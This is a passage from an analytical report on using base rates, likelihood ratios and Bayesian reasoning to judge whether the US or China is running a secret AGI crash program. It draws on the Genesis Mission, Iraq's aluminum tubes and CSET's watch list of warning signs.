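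The analyst would then come to the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". In October 2026 Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News (2026). Leading American companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. An analyst who shared Kuiken's assumptions would conclude that America's best AI was hidden.

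Almost every sign on the list would appear: size, growth, a national mission, wartime language, an intelligence chief in charge and hidden models. Most of them look different when examined closely.

The companies' spending has an obvious commercial explanation. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that the company's cloud business could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald, who counts the companies' mentions of superintelligence, recorded none for Amazon or Google. Companies also have ordinary reasons to hold models back, such as unfinished safety tests or the cost of running them for millions of users.

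In the Genesis order, Trump defined the mission as applying AI to scientific discovery and did not mention AGI. The Energy Department was to choose at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as nuclear fusion and critical materials. Scientific American noted that the order had no defined budget and came amid massive cuts to research grants. By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). That is less than 1 percent of what the four companies planned to spend that year.

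Trump told the task force to coordinate federal work and reach out to groups including consumers and religious organizations. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that he had not said what powers it would have.

Li Yan, who directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-backed think tank in Beijing, has already tried part of this exercise. In *America's Genesis Mission*, Li (2025) concluded that the mission's comparison with the Manhattan Project was little more than "a political rallying point". Li's best evidence was that the administration was cutting federal research funding while promising a historic effort, and that it would struggle to make agencies, laboratories and companies share their data. Li also argued that AI is too decentralized for a Manhattan-style project to work, but this is weaker evidence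 because governments sometimes start projects that don't suit the technology.

### Whether the United States is a fair comparison

A skeptic could reply that these are not false alarms, because the United States may be partway to hypothesis B, open national mobilization. In the Genesis order, Trump announced a race for "global technology dominance", put one department in charge and set deadlines of 60 to 270 days for its main steps. The office of Darío Gil, who leads the mission, was also reportedly diverting funds from other research to it, though Gil pushed back when Zhang (2026) asked him about the reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. If the reports are right, the United States is making at least a small version of the sacrifice that B predicts.

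The objection is reasonable, but the central features of B are missing. The mission's stated goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade. Trump told the Energy Department to identify available computing resources, including from industry partners, and made the work subject to funding from Congress. He did not order companies to take chips away from their customers, which would have brought the United States much closer to B.

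Signs based on size can be checked without settling the matter. Fitzgerald reports that the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 84 percent of their spending in all of 2024. They must therefore have spent about $250 billion in 2024, when the USCC was asking Congress for an AGI program because there wasn't one. Some of that money went on things like Amazon's warehouses. But even if half of it had nothing to do with AI, the rest would have reached Berg and Ho's threshold, so the size sign appeared before the Genesis Mission existed.

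The table counts several signs in four cases, treating the United States as a case without a crash program for now.

| Sign | Chinese electric vehicles | Chinese AI, 2017 to early 2020 | South Korean AI, 2025–26 | American AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending jumps within a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The government names a national priority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several teams or firms duplicate work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
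| The government invokes the Manhattan Project | No | No | No | Yes |
| The state takes supplies from paying customers for one project | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| One project controls most of the sector's capacity | No | No | No | No |

Four cases are too few to conclude that the top three signs always appear and the bottom two never do. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple correction, estimates the baseline as (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of cases and *k* is the number in which the sign appeared. A sign that appears in all four cases gets a baseline of 5/6, or 83 percent, and one that appears in none gets 1/6, or 17 percent. If the skeptic is right and we remove the United States, these baselines barely change, to 80 and 20 percent, but the baseline for Manhattan Project language falls from 33 to 20 percent.

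These percentages are rough. Two of the cases involve the same government, so they are not independent, and a different analyst might choose other cases. The baseline also depends on how the sign is worded. China routinely gives favored firms better access to land and credit, so "the state gives AI companies priority" would have a high baseline. Taking chips that other customers have already paid for is much rarer. To calculate a likelihood ratio, an analyst also needs to know how often the sign appears when there is a crash program.

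### What distorts a baseline

Announced sums can differ a lot from actual spending. In January 2026 the four American companies planned to spend at least $640 billion in total, and by October the forecast was about $730 billion. They had spent a little over $515 billion by the end of September, so they needed to spend more than $200 billion in the last quarter to meet the forecast. Microsoft had just cut its own forecast by $5 billion because of late deliveries. Government announcements are often vaguer. The $5 billion for Genesis consists of commitments. In October, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) described project awards totaling $159 million.

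Even past spending can be uncertain. Kennedy's estimate of $45.3 billion for electric vehicles in 2023 falls to $22.9 billion if he uses the Chinese tax authority's figure for the sales tax exemption. An analyst who compares a high estimate for AI with a low estimate for cars could make AI look twice as favored as it is. It is safest to compare announcements with announcements and spending with spending, using the same method for both industries.

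Relabeling is a second problem, because if an existing factory project is renamed an "AI manufacturing" project, the number of AI projects rises without any change in the work. After the 2017 plan, local governments and state-owned companies rushed to buy and promote AI to show they were carrying out the leadership's wishes, and Singer and Sheehan saw the same rush after DeepSeek's success in 2025. They call "AI+" a "policy meme" because it is more a rallying cry than a plan with assigned duties. Liaoning province responded to it with a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027.

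In an extreme example from the United States, Trump ordered federal agencies on September 29, 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Nine days later, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence for Science* (2026) used the new term for its latest research grants. A foreign analyst who counted mentions of superintelligence in American government documents would have seen a sharp increase that autumn. An analyst can detect such renaming by checking what a project was called a year earlier and whether its staff, equipment or budget has changed since.

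Counting data centers also overstates how much computing is being done, because some sit idle. Kendra Schaefer writes in the DigiChina collection that Chinese local governments raced to build data centers to meet official targets, often without considering whether the power grid could support them or whether anyone would use them.

Beijing is building a national network to pool computing power and send work to underused data centers. This could be mistaken for a sign of a crash program, which would also need to pool computing power, but the network's purpose is to stop waste. Analysts can tell the two apart by checking who gets the computing power. If thousands of ordinary users share it, the network is industrial policy.

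### Measuring a sign against its trend

The last distortion is that AI is growing almost everywhere, so nearly every measure of it reaches a record every year. A record is weak evidence of anything. It is more informative to ask how far a sign has moved from where it was already heading:

departure = actual value ÷ value expected from the trend

A departure of 1 means that the actual figure matched the trend, but favored sectors can rise well above that under ordinary industrial policy. China's support for electric vehicles averaged $16.3 billion a year from 2018 to 2020 with no clear trend, so an analyst would have expected about the same in 2021. The actual figure was $30.1 billion, a departure of 1.8, and the departure for 2022 was 2.8. Solar construction grew by 60 percent in 2022. The same growth in 2023 would have meant 141 gigawatts, but the actual figure was 216 gigawatts, a departure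 of 1.5. Chinese spending on AI at 1.8 times its trend would therefore be no more unusual than support for electric vehicles was in 2021.

The analyst can also correct for growth in the whole sector. The four American companies' spending rose by 84 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If investment in Chinese AI doubled over the same year, it would have risen only about 9 percent relative to the American companies' spending (2.00 / 1.84 = 1.09).

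This correction would hide a race to AGI between the United States and China, because each country's growth would make the other's look normal. Comparing AI with electric cars or solar power in the same country avoids this problem, because a race to AGI would not raise spending on those. It is best to do both comparisons and to choose the trend period before looking at the latest figure, since it's easy to find a starting year that makes any increase look dramatic.

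An analyst who checks only total state support for a departure would also miss a program that officials funded by taking money from other sectors. Applying the same formula to AI's share of that support can catch it. Shares also change in normal times. A study quoted by the Alliance for American Manufacturing, a trade group, found that new Chinese subsidies shifted from metals, paper and textiles towards solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles between 2009 and 2022. That shift took more than a decade, so a similar move towards AI within a year or two would be harder to explain as ordinary industrial policy.

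## Measuring how far a sign separates the explanations

To measure a sign's diagnosticity, an analyst has to compare its baseline with how often it would appear if there were a crash program. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book written for CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) recommends asking, for each hypothesis, how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true.

Dividing one of those probabilities by the other gives the likelihood ratio. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* uses the example of a country moving troops to its border. If an analyst thinks the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it isn't, the ratio is 2. If the move is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the analyst has learned nothing about the risk of war.

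### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, named after an eighteenth-century clergyman, connects this ratio to the analyst's beliefs:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 5 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 19. The prior odds are the analyst's odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are those afterwards. The likelihood ratio here is the probability of seeing the evidence if there is a crash program, divided by the probability of seeing it if there isn't. To turn odds back into a probability, the analyst divides the odds by one plus the odds.

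Suppose an analyst gives a crash program a 5 percent chance and then sees a surge in the government's AI budget. (All the probabilities for AI signs in this section are illustrative.) A crash program would produce a surge 95 percent of the time, but a surge would also happen 80 percent of the time without one. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. Multiplying the starting odds of 1/19 by 1.19 gives odds of about 0.063, which is a probability of about 6 percent.

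Now suppose that many of the country's leading AI researchers disappear from public work, and that this would happen 50 percent of the time with a crash program and 2 percent of the time without one. The ratio is 25, which raises the probability of a crash program from 5 percent to about 57 percent. So a sign that a crash program produces only half the time can be much stronger evidence than one that it almost always produces.

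Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes a CIA project from the 1970s that used this kind of reasoning to estimate the risk of war in the Middle East. In one worked example, the Israeli finance minister says that the country's economy is one of "war and scarcity". The analyst thinks this remark is 99 percent likely if Israel is about to attack Syria and 80 percent likely if it isn't, so the probability of an attack rises only from 10 to 12 percent. The ominous remark is about as weak a sign as the budget surge.

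A common mistake is to look only at how well the evidence fits the alarming explanation. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic* (Pope and Jøsang, 2005) repeats an example in which analysts detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and conclude that the country is probably enriching uranium. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so the gas would often turn up in an oil-producing country with no nuclear program.

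### Why ten weak signs may be worth no more than one

Weak signs can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Zlotnick illustrates this in *A Theorem for Prediction* with two boxes of poker chips. One box is 60 percent red and 40 percent blue, and the other is the reverse. Drawing one red chip favors the mostly red box by only 3 to 2, but drawing 56 red chips in 100 draws favors it by well over 100 to 1.

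People tend to underestimate this effect. In experiments at the University of Michigan, people judged a series of events that might lead to war. When their own likelihood ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favor of war, they typically gave odds of 2 to 1.

By the same arithmetic, ten independent signs as weak as the budget surge would have a combined ratio of about 5.6 (1.1875 to the tenth power), raising the probability of a crash program from 5 percent to about 23 percent. Someone who found all ten might feel that some alarm was justified.

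The poker chip draws are independent because the gambler puts each chip back before drawing the next, but budgets, construction, computer chip purchases and hiring can all rise because of one AI boom. Suppose that all ten signs always appear in a boom and never appear without one, and that the chance of a boom is 95 percent with a crash program and 80 percent without one. After seeing the first sign, the analyst can infer the boom and should expect the other nine under either hypothesis. All ten signs together then have a ratio of 1.19, the same as the first sign alone, and the probability of a crash program stays at about 6 percent.

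Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are conditionally independent, which means that, once we assume a particular hypothesis is true, seeing one sign doesn't change the probability of another. If they are dependent, the analyst needs a different ratio for the second sign:

ratio for the second sign = P(second sign, given the first and a crash program) ÷ P(second sign, given the first and no crash program)

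A hiring spree might have a ratio of 1.2 on its own but only 1.01 after a budget surge, because a government that has just raised its AI budget will probably pay for more researchers whatever its aims are.

Analysts can rarely estimate these combined probabilities well, so grouping the signs is more practical. Zlotnick's rule is to merge items so closely related that judging them separately would be double counting, such as successive photographs of the same missile site under construction. For AI, the analyst can group signs that a single ordinary event could have produced and give each group one ratio, however many signs it contains. For example, a boom could explain budgets, construction, chip purchases and salaries, and a new slogan from Beijing could explain speeches, provincial plans and renamed projects.

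Dependence between signs can also make them stronger evidence together than apart. Researchers sometimes leave public work for ordinary reasons, and chips sometimes go missing from trade records because of smuggling. If the missing researchers and chips turn up at the same closed site, those explanations fit poorly, because neither would lead us to expect the two together. Merging signs is a safe default when one ordinary cause explains them all, but here it would discard information.

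### A separate ratio for each rival

"Crash program" and "no crash program" each cover several of the six hypotheses described earlier, and the ratio for a sign can change depending on which two hypotheses are compared. With more than two hypotheses, the analyst multiplies the prior probability of each by the probability of seeing the sign if that hypothesis is true, then divides each result by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 100 percent. The CIA's Middle East project tracked four hypotheses in this way.

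Suppose a government takes chips from paying customers and gives them to a single project.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of the sign | Ratio for A against it | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Secret state crash program | 3% | 50% | | 28% |
| B. Open national mobilization | 2% | 75% | 0.67 | 28% |
| C. Industrial policy to spread AI | 40% | 2% | 25 | 15% |
| D. Companies pursuing AGI | 35% | 2% | 25 | 13% |
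| E. Hedging | 15% | 5% | 10 | 14% |
| F. Program for show or deception | 5% | 2% | 25 | 2% |

The sign is 25 times as likely under a secret crash program as under ordinary commerce. But it is slightly more likely under open mobilization than under a secret program, so the ratio between those two is below 1. The secret program was 1.5 times as likely as open mobilization before the sign appeared, and the two are equally likely afterwards. An analyst who reported only the ratio of 25 might lead readers to think that the program was secret. Telling a secret program from open mobilization requires a different sign, such as whether the government published the order.

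The same sign can also lose its value as other evidence comes in. Zlotnick describes a large country that threatens a small neighbor for weeks and then moves troops to the border. By then the threats have already ruled out harmless intent, leaving invasion or extreme pressure short of invasion. Troop movements are about equally likely under both, so they do little to separate the two, even though in hindsight they look like clear evidence of a coming invasion. Similarly, once officials have promised AGI by a deadline, another speech does little to separate open mobilization from a program for show.

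Schweitzer warns that if an analyst calls a sign impossible under a hypothesis and the sign then appears, the hypothesis's probability drops to zero and no later evidence can raise it. It is safer to enter a very small number.

Events that change what a government does need different treatment. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned Moscow against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. He presumably hoped to deter the Soviets, which would lower the probability of missiles. A mechanical analyst would instead raise it, reasoning that Kennedy was more likely to issue warnings if missiles were coming. For such cases Zlotnick advises judging the effect directly, by asking what the odds would be after the event if they had been even before it. An American decision to start an AGI program should be treated the same way as evidence about China, because it might persuade Chinese leaders to start one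 too.

### When the source may be wrong

So far the analyst has known for certain that the researchers disappeared. Usually the analyst would have only a report that they did. Suppose that the source notices a real disappearance 80 percent of the time, but also reports one 10 percent of the time when nothing has happened. The chance of receiving a report is then:

- with a crash program, (0.50 × 0.80) + (0.50 × 0.10) = 45 percent
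- without one, (0.02 × 0.80) + (0.98 × 0.10) = 11.4 percent

The ratio falls from 25 to about 4, and the probability of a crash program rises to only 17 percent instead of 57. Without a crash program, real disappearances are so rare that most reports of them would be false. The same source would barely lower the budget surge's ratio, from 1.19 to 1.16. So a good source matters most for the signs with the highest ratios.

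For reports that may be pure invention, Zlotnick suggests the shortcut of raising the ratio to the power of the source's reliability. If the source is right half the time, a ratio of 25 becomes 5, its square root. A completely unreliable source reduces any ratio to 1.

The reliability rating has to come from the source's record. If analysts distrust a source because its report seems implausible, they are using their existing opinion to judge the evidence that might change it. By 1962 American intelligence had received more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba from agents and refugees, and aerial photographs had confirmed none of them. An analyst who thought Moscow would never send missiles there would naturally distrust the next report. Zlotnick avoids this problem by setting aside whether the reports are true and asking how much more likely such reports would be if missiles were coming than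 if they were not.

Heuer describes the error of treating information as certain when one is only 70 or 80 percent sure of it. If a report is 75 percent likely to be true, and an event is 75 percent likely to happen if the report is true, the chance of both is only 56 percent.

Repeated reports from one source can look like independent confirmation. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of prewar intelligence on Iraq describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) circulated almost 100 reports about mobile germ-weapons facilities between January 2000 and September 2001. All of them came from one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who was making the story up. The *Case Study* also found that frequent items on one topic in the president's daily briefing gave an impression of confirmation even when they shared a source. An analyst should treat reports that share a source as one group with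 one reliability rating.

### Iraq's aluminum tubes

The best-known case of evidence that fits two explanations began in March 2001, when American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. Analysts obtained samples after a shipment was seized overseas. The tubes might have been rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin at very high speed to enrich uranium, or bodies for small artillery rockets.

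In April 2001, a junior CIA analyst first championed the theory that the tubes were for centrifuges, according to PeaceLink's *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*. The CIA and the DIA adopted it. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which had the government's conventional weapons experts, advised that the tubes were poor choices for rockets. The Department of Energy, which had the centrifuge experts, thought rockets were more likely, and the State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed with the department.

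| Feature of the tubes | As centrifuge rotors | As rocket bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Usable | Same as in Iraq's own 81-millimeter rockets, and in rockets made by 14 other countries |
| Diameter | Workable but too small to be efficient | Exact match |
| Wall thickness | Too thick, according to the Department of Energy | Exact match |
| Precision | Less than Iraq had required for earlier centrifuges | More than rockets seemed to need, though inexperienced engineers copying a design often ask for too much |

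The number of tubes Iraq ordered was ambiguous too. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), the CIA took the size of the order to mean that Iraq was planning a plant with tens of thousands of centrifuges. But the WMD Commission reported that the tubes were enough for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, and the Department of Energy pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run that many.

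In a joint estimate in October 2002, most U.S. intelligence agencies judged that the aluminum tubes were "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The estimate also described the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of high priority. The Department of Energy had asked an American manufacturer to quote a price for tubes without the unusual precision, and the manufacturer quoted $19.27 a tube.

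After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the program and found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild it after 1991. The group concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes, though some details fit that explanation badly. Iraq had previously used less precise tubes in its rockets, and it accepted lower-quality local ones just before the war. The group attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors.

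The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) notes that careful analysts can be completely wrong and careless ones completely right, so a wrong conclusion doesn't prove that the reasoning was bad. But in this case the committee found that the information available before the war had pointed to rockets, and the WMD Commission agreed.

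According to the commission, analysts concentrated on whether the tubes could be used in centrifuges. Everyone agreed that they could, but this shows only that Iraq had some chance of ordering them if it wanted centrifuges. The analysts also needed to ask how likely Iraq was to choose these tubes for each purpose. Suppose Iraq had a 50 percent chance of ordering them if it wanted rockets, since they matched the ones it already used, and a 5 percent chance if it wanted centrifuges. The evidence would then favor rockets by 10 to 1.

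Whether Iraq had a nuclear program is a separate question, because its army wanted rockets either way. On the same figures, the chance of seeing the order would be 50 percent without a program and 52.5 percent with one, since a program would add a second reason to buy. The ratio is 1.05, which would raise an analyst's estimate that a program existed from 50 percent to 51. Under these assumptions, the agencies' main evidence for a nuclear program was even weaker than the budget surge.

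The Department of Energy considered what the tubes were for separately from whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, but it still got the second question wrong. Its analysts thought the tubes were for rockets, but they also thought Iraq was rebuilding the program, partly because of reports that it had sought uranium from Niger. Those reports came from forged documents, one of which dated a meeting "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that day was a Friday.

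The Army's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's 81-millimeter rocket, though the Department of Energy had published them in August 2001. Their mistaken opinion strengthened the CIA's belief that the tubes were for centrifuges. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency declined because it had already decided what the tubes were for. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* concludes that the Department of Energy's analysts were effectively shut out of the process.

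The Army's analysts made a worse mistake with Iraq's denials. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, but it would have said so whether or not it was true, so the statement should have had a ratio of about 1. The analysts called it "a poorly disguised cover story" and counted it in favor of centrifuges. If a denial raises the probability of centrifuges, the absence of a denial must lower it, and it is hard to believe that an Iraqi confession would have made these analysts think centrifuges less likely.

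After the 1991 Gulf War, the intelligence agencies discovered that Iraq's nuclear program was much larger than they had thought, and the WMD Commission accepted that it was reasonable for analysts to suspect Iraq again. But that history should be counted once, in the prior, and analysts who also used it to reinterpret each new piece of evidence were counting it many times.

Like the tubes, AI chips and data centers have two uses. Showing that a data center could train an AGI system doesn't establish that it was built to do so, just as showing that the tubes could spin didn't establish what they were for. An analyst learns more by asking whether the data center's design, location and users make more sense for one enormous project than for ordinary customers.

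### Whether invented numbers are worth having

Nobody has measured how often crash AGI programs make researchers disappear, so a critic could say that the calculations above only make guesses look scientific. Many intelligence professionals have had the same objection. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA military analyst, told WUSF (2014) that there had been "a real injunction" against using numbers to explain probability. In 2007 the National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, wrote that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend".

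An analyst who writes, without giving numbers, that a budget surge "suggests" a crash program is still guessing how often surges happen without one, and readers can't see or dispute that guess. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) rejects the blanket objection to numbers and recommends guarding against false precision. Analysts can rate the quality of their evidence, state their confidence, and give ranges that show how the answer changes under different assumptions.

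The table applies the last of these to the two signs from the start of the section. It varies the prior for both signs and the baseline for the missing researchers.

| Prior | After a budget surge | After researchers disappear, baseline 10% | Baseline 2% | Baseline 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 6% | 21% | 57% | 84% |
| 20% | 23% | 56% | 86% | 96% |

The budget surge is very weak evidence in every row, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the exact prior. The missing researchers are always the stronger sign. But the final probability ranges from 5 to 96 percent, so the earlier figure of 57 percent illustrates the method and should not be quoted as a finding.

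The 2 percent baseline is hard to justify. Under the rule of succession used earlier, an analyst would need 48 cases without a crash program, and no disappearance in any of them, to get a baseline that low. Four such cases would give 17 percent. The ratio would then be 3, and the probability would rise from 5 percent to only about 14 percent. The 50 percent figure is no better supported, because there have been few crash programs to count.

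Coarse categories require less precise data. An analyst could call a ratio below 2 weak, 2 to 10 moderate and above 10 strong. Two people who estimate a ratio at 15 and 40 would then agree that the sign is strong. The missing researchers would count as a moderate or strong sign depending on the baseline, and the analyst should say so.

Reporting how far the evidence has moved the odds also helps, because readers can apply that shift to their own priors. In 1967 CIA researchers went back through the evidence available before the Cuban missile crisis. They started with odds of 10 to 1 against the Soviets sending strategic missiles. The evidence brought the odds down to 3 to 1 against by mid-September 1962 and to even by the end of the first week of October. Since the starting odds were largely a guess, the tenfold shift is more informative than the final figure. However, the researchers already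 knew how the crisis had turned out, which may have influenced how much weight they gave the evidence.

Ranges and categories don't help if the true explanation is missing from the list. Schweitzer quotes the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who noticed that the enemy always had three courses open and usually took the fourth. Ranges and categories also don't help if every estimate is biased in the same direction, as an analyst's might be if they were sure that China is hiding something. Some of Schweitzer's analysts adjusted their figures to get the result they wanted, and the project largely stopped this by removing their names from the charts.

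Analysts also have little track record to check the numbers against. Schweitzer's teams correctly forecast that several feared conflicts would not break out, but with no war among the cases, nobody could tell whether the method would have given warning of one. Estimates of the chance of a crash AGI program have the same weakness, because an analyst who always answered "no" might also be right for years.

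## Sorting a published list of warning signs

In July 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published an early watch list for advanced AI in *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022). The lead author, William Hannas, had been the CIA's senior expert on analyzing China from open sources. He and his colleagues wanted to find out from public information "who in China is taking what steps" towards general AI. They used "general AI" to mean software that can handle unfamiliar situations on its own, whether or not it matches human ability.

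The CSET team wasn't trying to detect a crash program, so they aren't at fault if many of the signs on their list don't reveal one. But an analyst who is trying to would probably start from a list like this, and needs to know which entries would help. One of the team's reasons for watching China closely was to avoid false alarms, since hype might push Americans into their own crash program and a needless arms race. They cited the missile gap as a precedent.

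### How CSET built its monitoring system

The team began with about 30 Chinese organizations working on machine learning, brain-inspired AI, or brain-computer interfaces. They added Chinese presenters at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes, and people who had published relevant papers in Chinese journals. An analyst can use the resulting database of people and organizations to look up who works or publishes with whom.

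The team then needed signs to look for. Indicators already existed for weapons of mass destruction, but there was "no ready-made compilation" for general AI, because experts didn't agree on the goal and there were no precedents. So the team used what they had read about AI and AGI to draw up their own lists of 31 general signs, 20 research topics that might deserve attention, and many keywords, most in both English and Chinese.

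Software periodically searches the database, a large collection of scholarly papers, and the internet for the keywords. Matches produce alerts, and analysts decide which ones matter. The software also collects news articles and plots how often they mention each topic. The team called the lists a first attempt and asked for a permanent staff of 11, more than half of them Chinese linguists, to run the system.

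Some of the keywords would produce alerts that have nothing to do with AGI. The Chinese translation of "architecture search", a way of designing neural networks, uses the word for buildings. The list also includes "relative strength index", a stock-trading measure that shares its abbreviation, RSI, with recursive self-improvement.

Even when an analyst tracks the right keyword, its meaning can change. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, the Chinese term for general AI could safely be read as "general-purpose AI" when Beijing used it in 2017. In the new five-year plan, officials treat it as separate from general-purpose models. An analyst who plotted mentions of the term from 2017 to 2026 would be combining two different meanings in one count.

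### Sorting the general signs

The table sorts 30 of the 31 general signs by how well they would distinguish a crash program from the alternatives. The letters refer to the hypotheses described earlier: A is a secret crash program, B is open national mobilization, and C is industrial policy to spread AI.

| Group | Signs on the CSET list | Reason for the placing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected under every hypothesis | Larger budgets; investment decisions | Governments fund any sector they favor, and companies spend what investors give them |
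| | Expansion of physical plant | Companies build for customers, and local governments build to meet targets |
| | Better algorithms, chips, hardware and computing speed | Every AI developer wants these |
| | AI in new and significant areas | This is the purpose of industrial policy |
| | Specialists from abroad; work with advanced foreign companies | Companies that are behind try to learn from the leaders |
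| | AGI seminars; statements by dedicated organizations; expressions of intent; talk of an arms race or of one dominant power; articles defining intelligence; claims about the Turing test | Words are cheap and can attract money |
| | AI safety research | Regulators and customers ask for it |
| | Advances in neuroscience and brain imaging; more research on primates | Medicine needs these too |
| | Hacks of technology companies and large data holdings | Spies and criminals have many other uses for designs and data |
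| Separate some hypotheses | Concentrated compute | Likely under A and B, but unlikely under C, which spreads it among many users |
| | Unusual procurement | The buyer's identity can separate a state project from a company's |
| | Known researchers gathering in one place | Likely under A and B, though one successful company could also attract them |
| | Research at universities tied to the defense industry | Separates military from civilian work, but not AGI from drones |
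| | New rules that keep training data in the country | Suggest state control, but privacy or security could explain them |
| Rare without a state program | Researchers or lines of research disappearing | Companies seldom hide who works for them |
| | Secret AI programs | Companies need customers, and ministries want credit for growth |

So 23 of the 31 signs would be of little use to an analyst. For example, according to Lawfare, Beijing was offering companies vouchers for computing power in 2026, and other local governments were using subsidies to attract AI developers. Both count as larger budgets under C. As an example from commercial competition, Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reports that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department, and that its rival Zhipu planned to use money from a share listing to pursue AGI.

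Several of the more useful entries need tighter wording. CSET put "increases in" and "concentrations of" compute in a single entry, but increases happen almost everywhere. Its example of suspicious procurement is police or intelligence ministries buying AI software, which suggests surveillance rather than an AGI program. The purchase of tens of thousands of training chips by an agency with no customers would be more informative.

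In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he correctly warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Such silence is weaker evidence in AI, because AI companies have commercial secrets to protect. In 2023 OpenAI withheld most technical details of its GPT-4 model, citing competition and safety, though it was no secret where its researchers worked. A halt in publication is therefore a moderate sign at best. It is much stranger if the researchers also leave their jobs and nobody can say who employs them.

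The entry for secret programs is more a conclusion than a sign, because an analyst would need other evidence to discover such a program. Armed forces also run secret AI projects for drones and code-breaking, so only a very large and general secret project would be evidence for A.

The table leaves out one sign, "reward hacking". In machine learning, the term usually means a system finds a way to score well without doing its task. CSET used it to mean that China takes part in international AI safety projects to win trust and distract observers from what it is doing elsewhere. Outsiders can't observe that motive, and sincere cooperation would look the same. It's also unclear whether safety work is evidence for or against a crash program, since a government in a great hurry might skip it. An analyst who treats both safety work and its absence as suspicious makes the same mistake as the Army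 analysts who counted Iraq's denials as evidence of centrifuges.

### Xiamen and Wuhan

The CSET team reported two tests of their approach, one they called a success and one they called a failure.

The success was Xiamen University, in southeast China, where the AGI researcher Hugo de Garis had started an artificial brain project in 2008. The project had about 20 people and ended around 2011, and a 2017 survey of the world's AGI projects dropped it. When the CSET team searched again in 2021, they found a revived AI institute with an unusually large number of tenured and tenure-track posts. One of its professors had called a solution to AI's tendency to forget old skills the "key to AGI". Xiamen researchers had also written 93 papers with colleagues at Tencent, 46 with Huawei, 24 with Baidu, 16 with the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and 11 with Alibaba.

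Hannas and colleagues did not find a "hot" AGI program at Xiamen. They thought this was probably "a distinction without a difference", because the university was clearly moving back towards AGI research. That is reasonable if the question is who does AGI research, but the distinction matters most to someone looking for a crash program. The co-written papers are, if anything, slight evidence against A, because a secret program would be unlikely to publish with four competing companies.

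The failure concerned Wuhan. In mid-2021, the team ranked Chinese institutions by the number of AI papers they had published in Chinese journals in 2020 and was surprised to find Wuhan University's School of Information Management second, with 1,249 papers. Two other Wuhan universities were in the top 20.

The team then remembered two large grants that they had earlier set aside as outliers. Both went to scientists at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, also in Wuhan. One was for $10.2 million and the other for $2.8 million, while the average grant for similar research was about $115,000. The $10.2 million grant exceeded the total of the other 69 grants the team had found for 2018. They had also missed the opening of a large AI computing center in May 2021, and a plan announced that month for a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform".

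China has a history of moving sensitive research inland, as it did with its nuclear weapons complex at Mianyang, so the team suggested that AI work in the provinces deserves attention. They conceded that the pattern might not extend to AI. The evidence for secrecy in Wuhan is poor, since the people behind the platform announced it themselves.

The paper count was also less striking than it looked. Wuhan's school had already ranked first in 2015, with 1,037 papers, and its output grew by 20 percent in five years, more slowly than that of 16 of the other 19 institutions in the table. Renmin University in Beijing went from 221 papers to 770.

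The grants are harder to dismiss as ordinary, but they funded brain mapping and imaging, which are also useful to medicine. Their size is weak evidence either way, because the American bomb project started with a small grant, but most small grants never lead to such a project.

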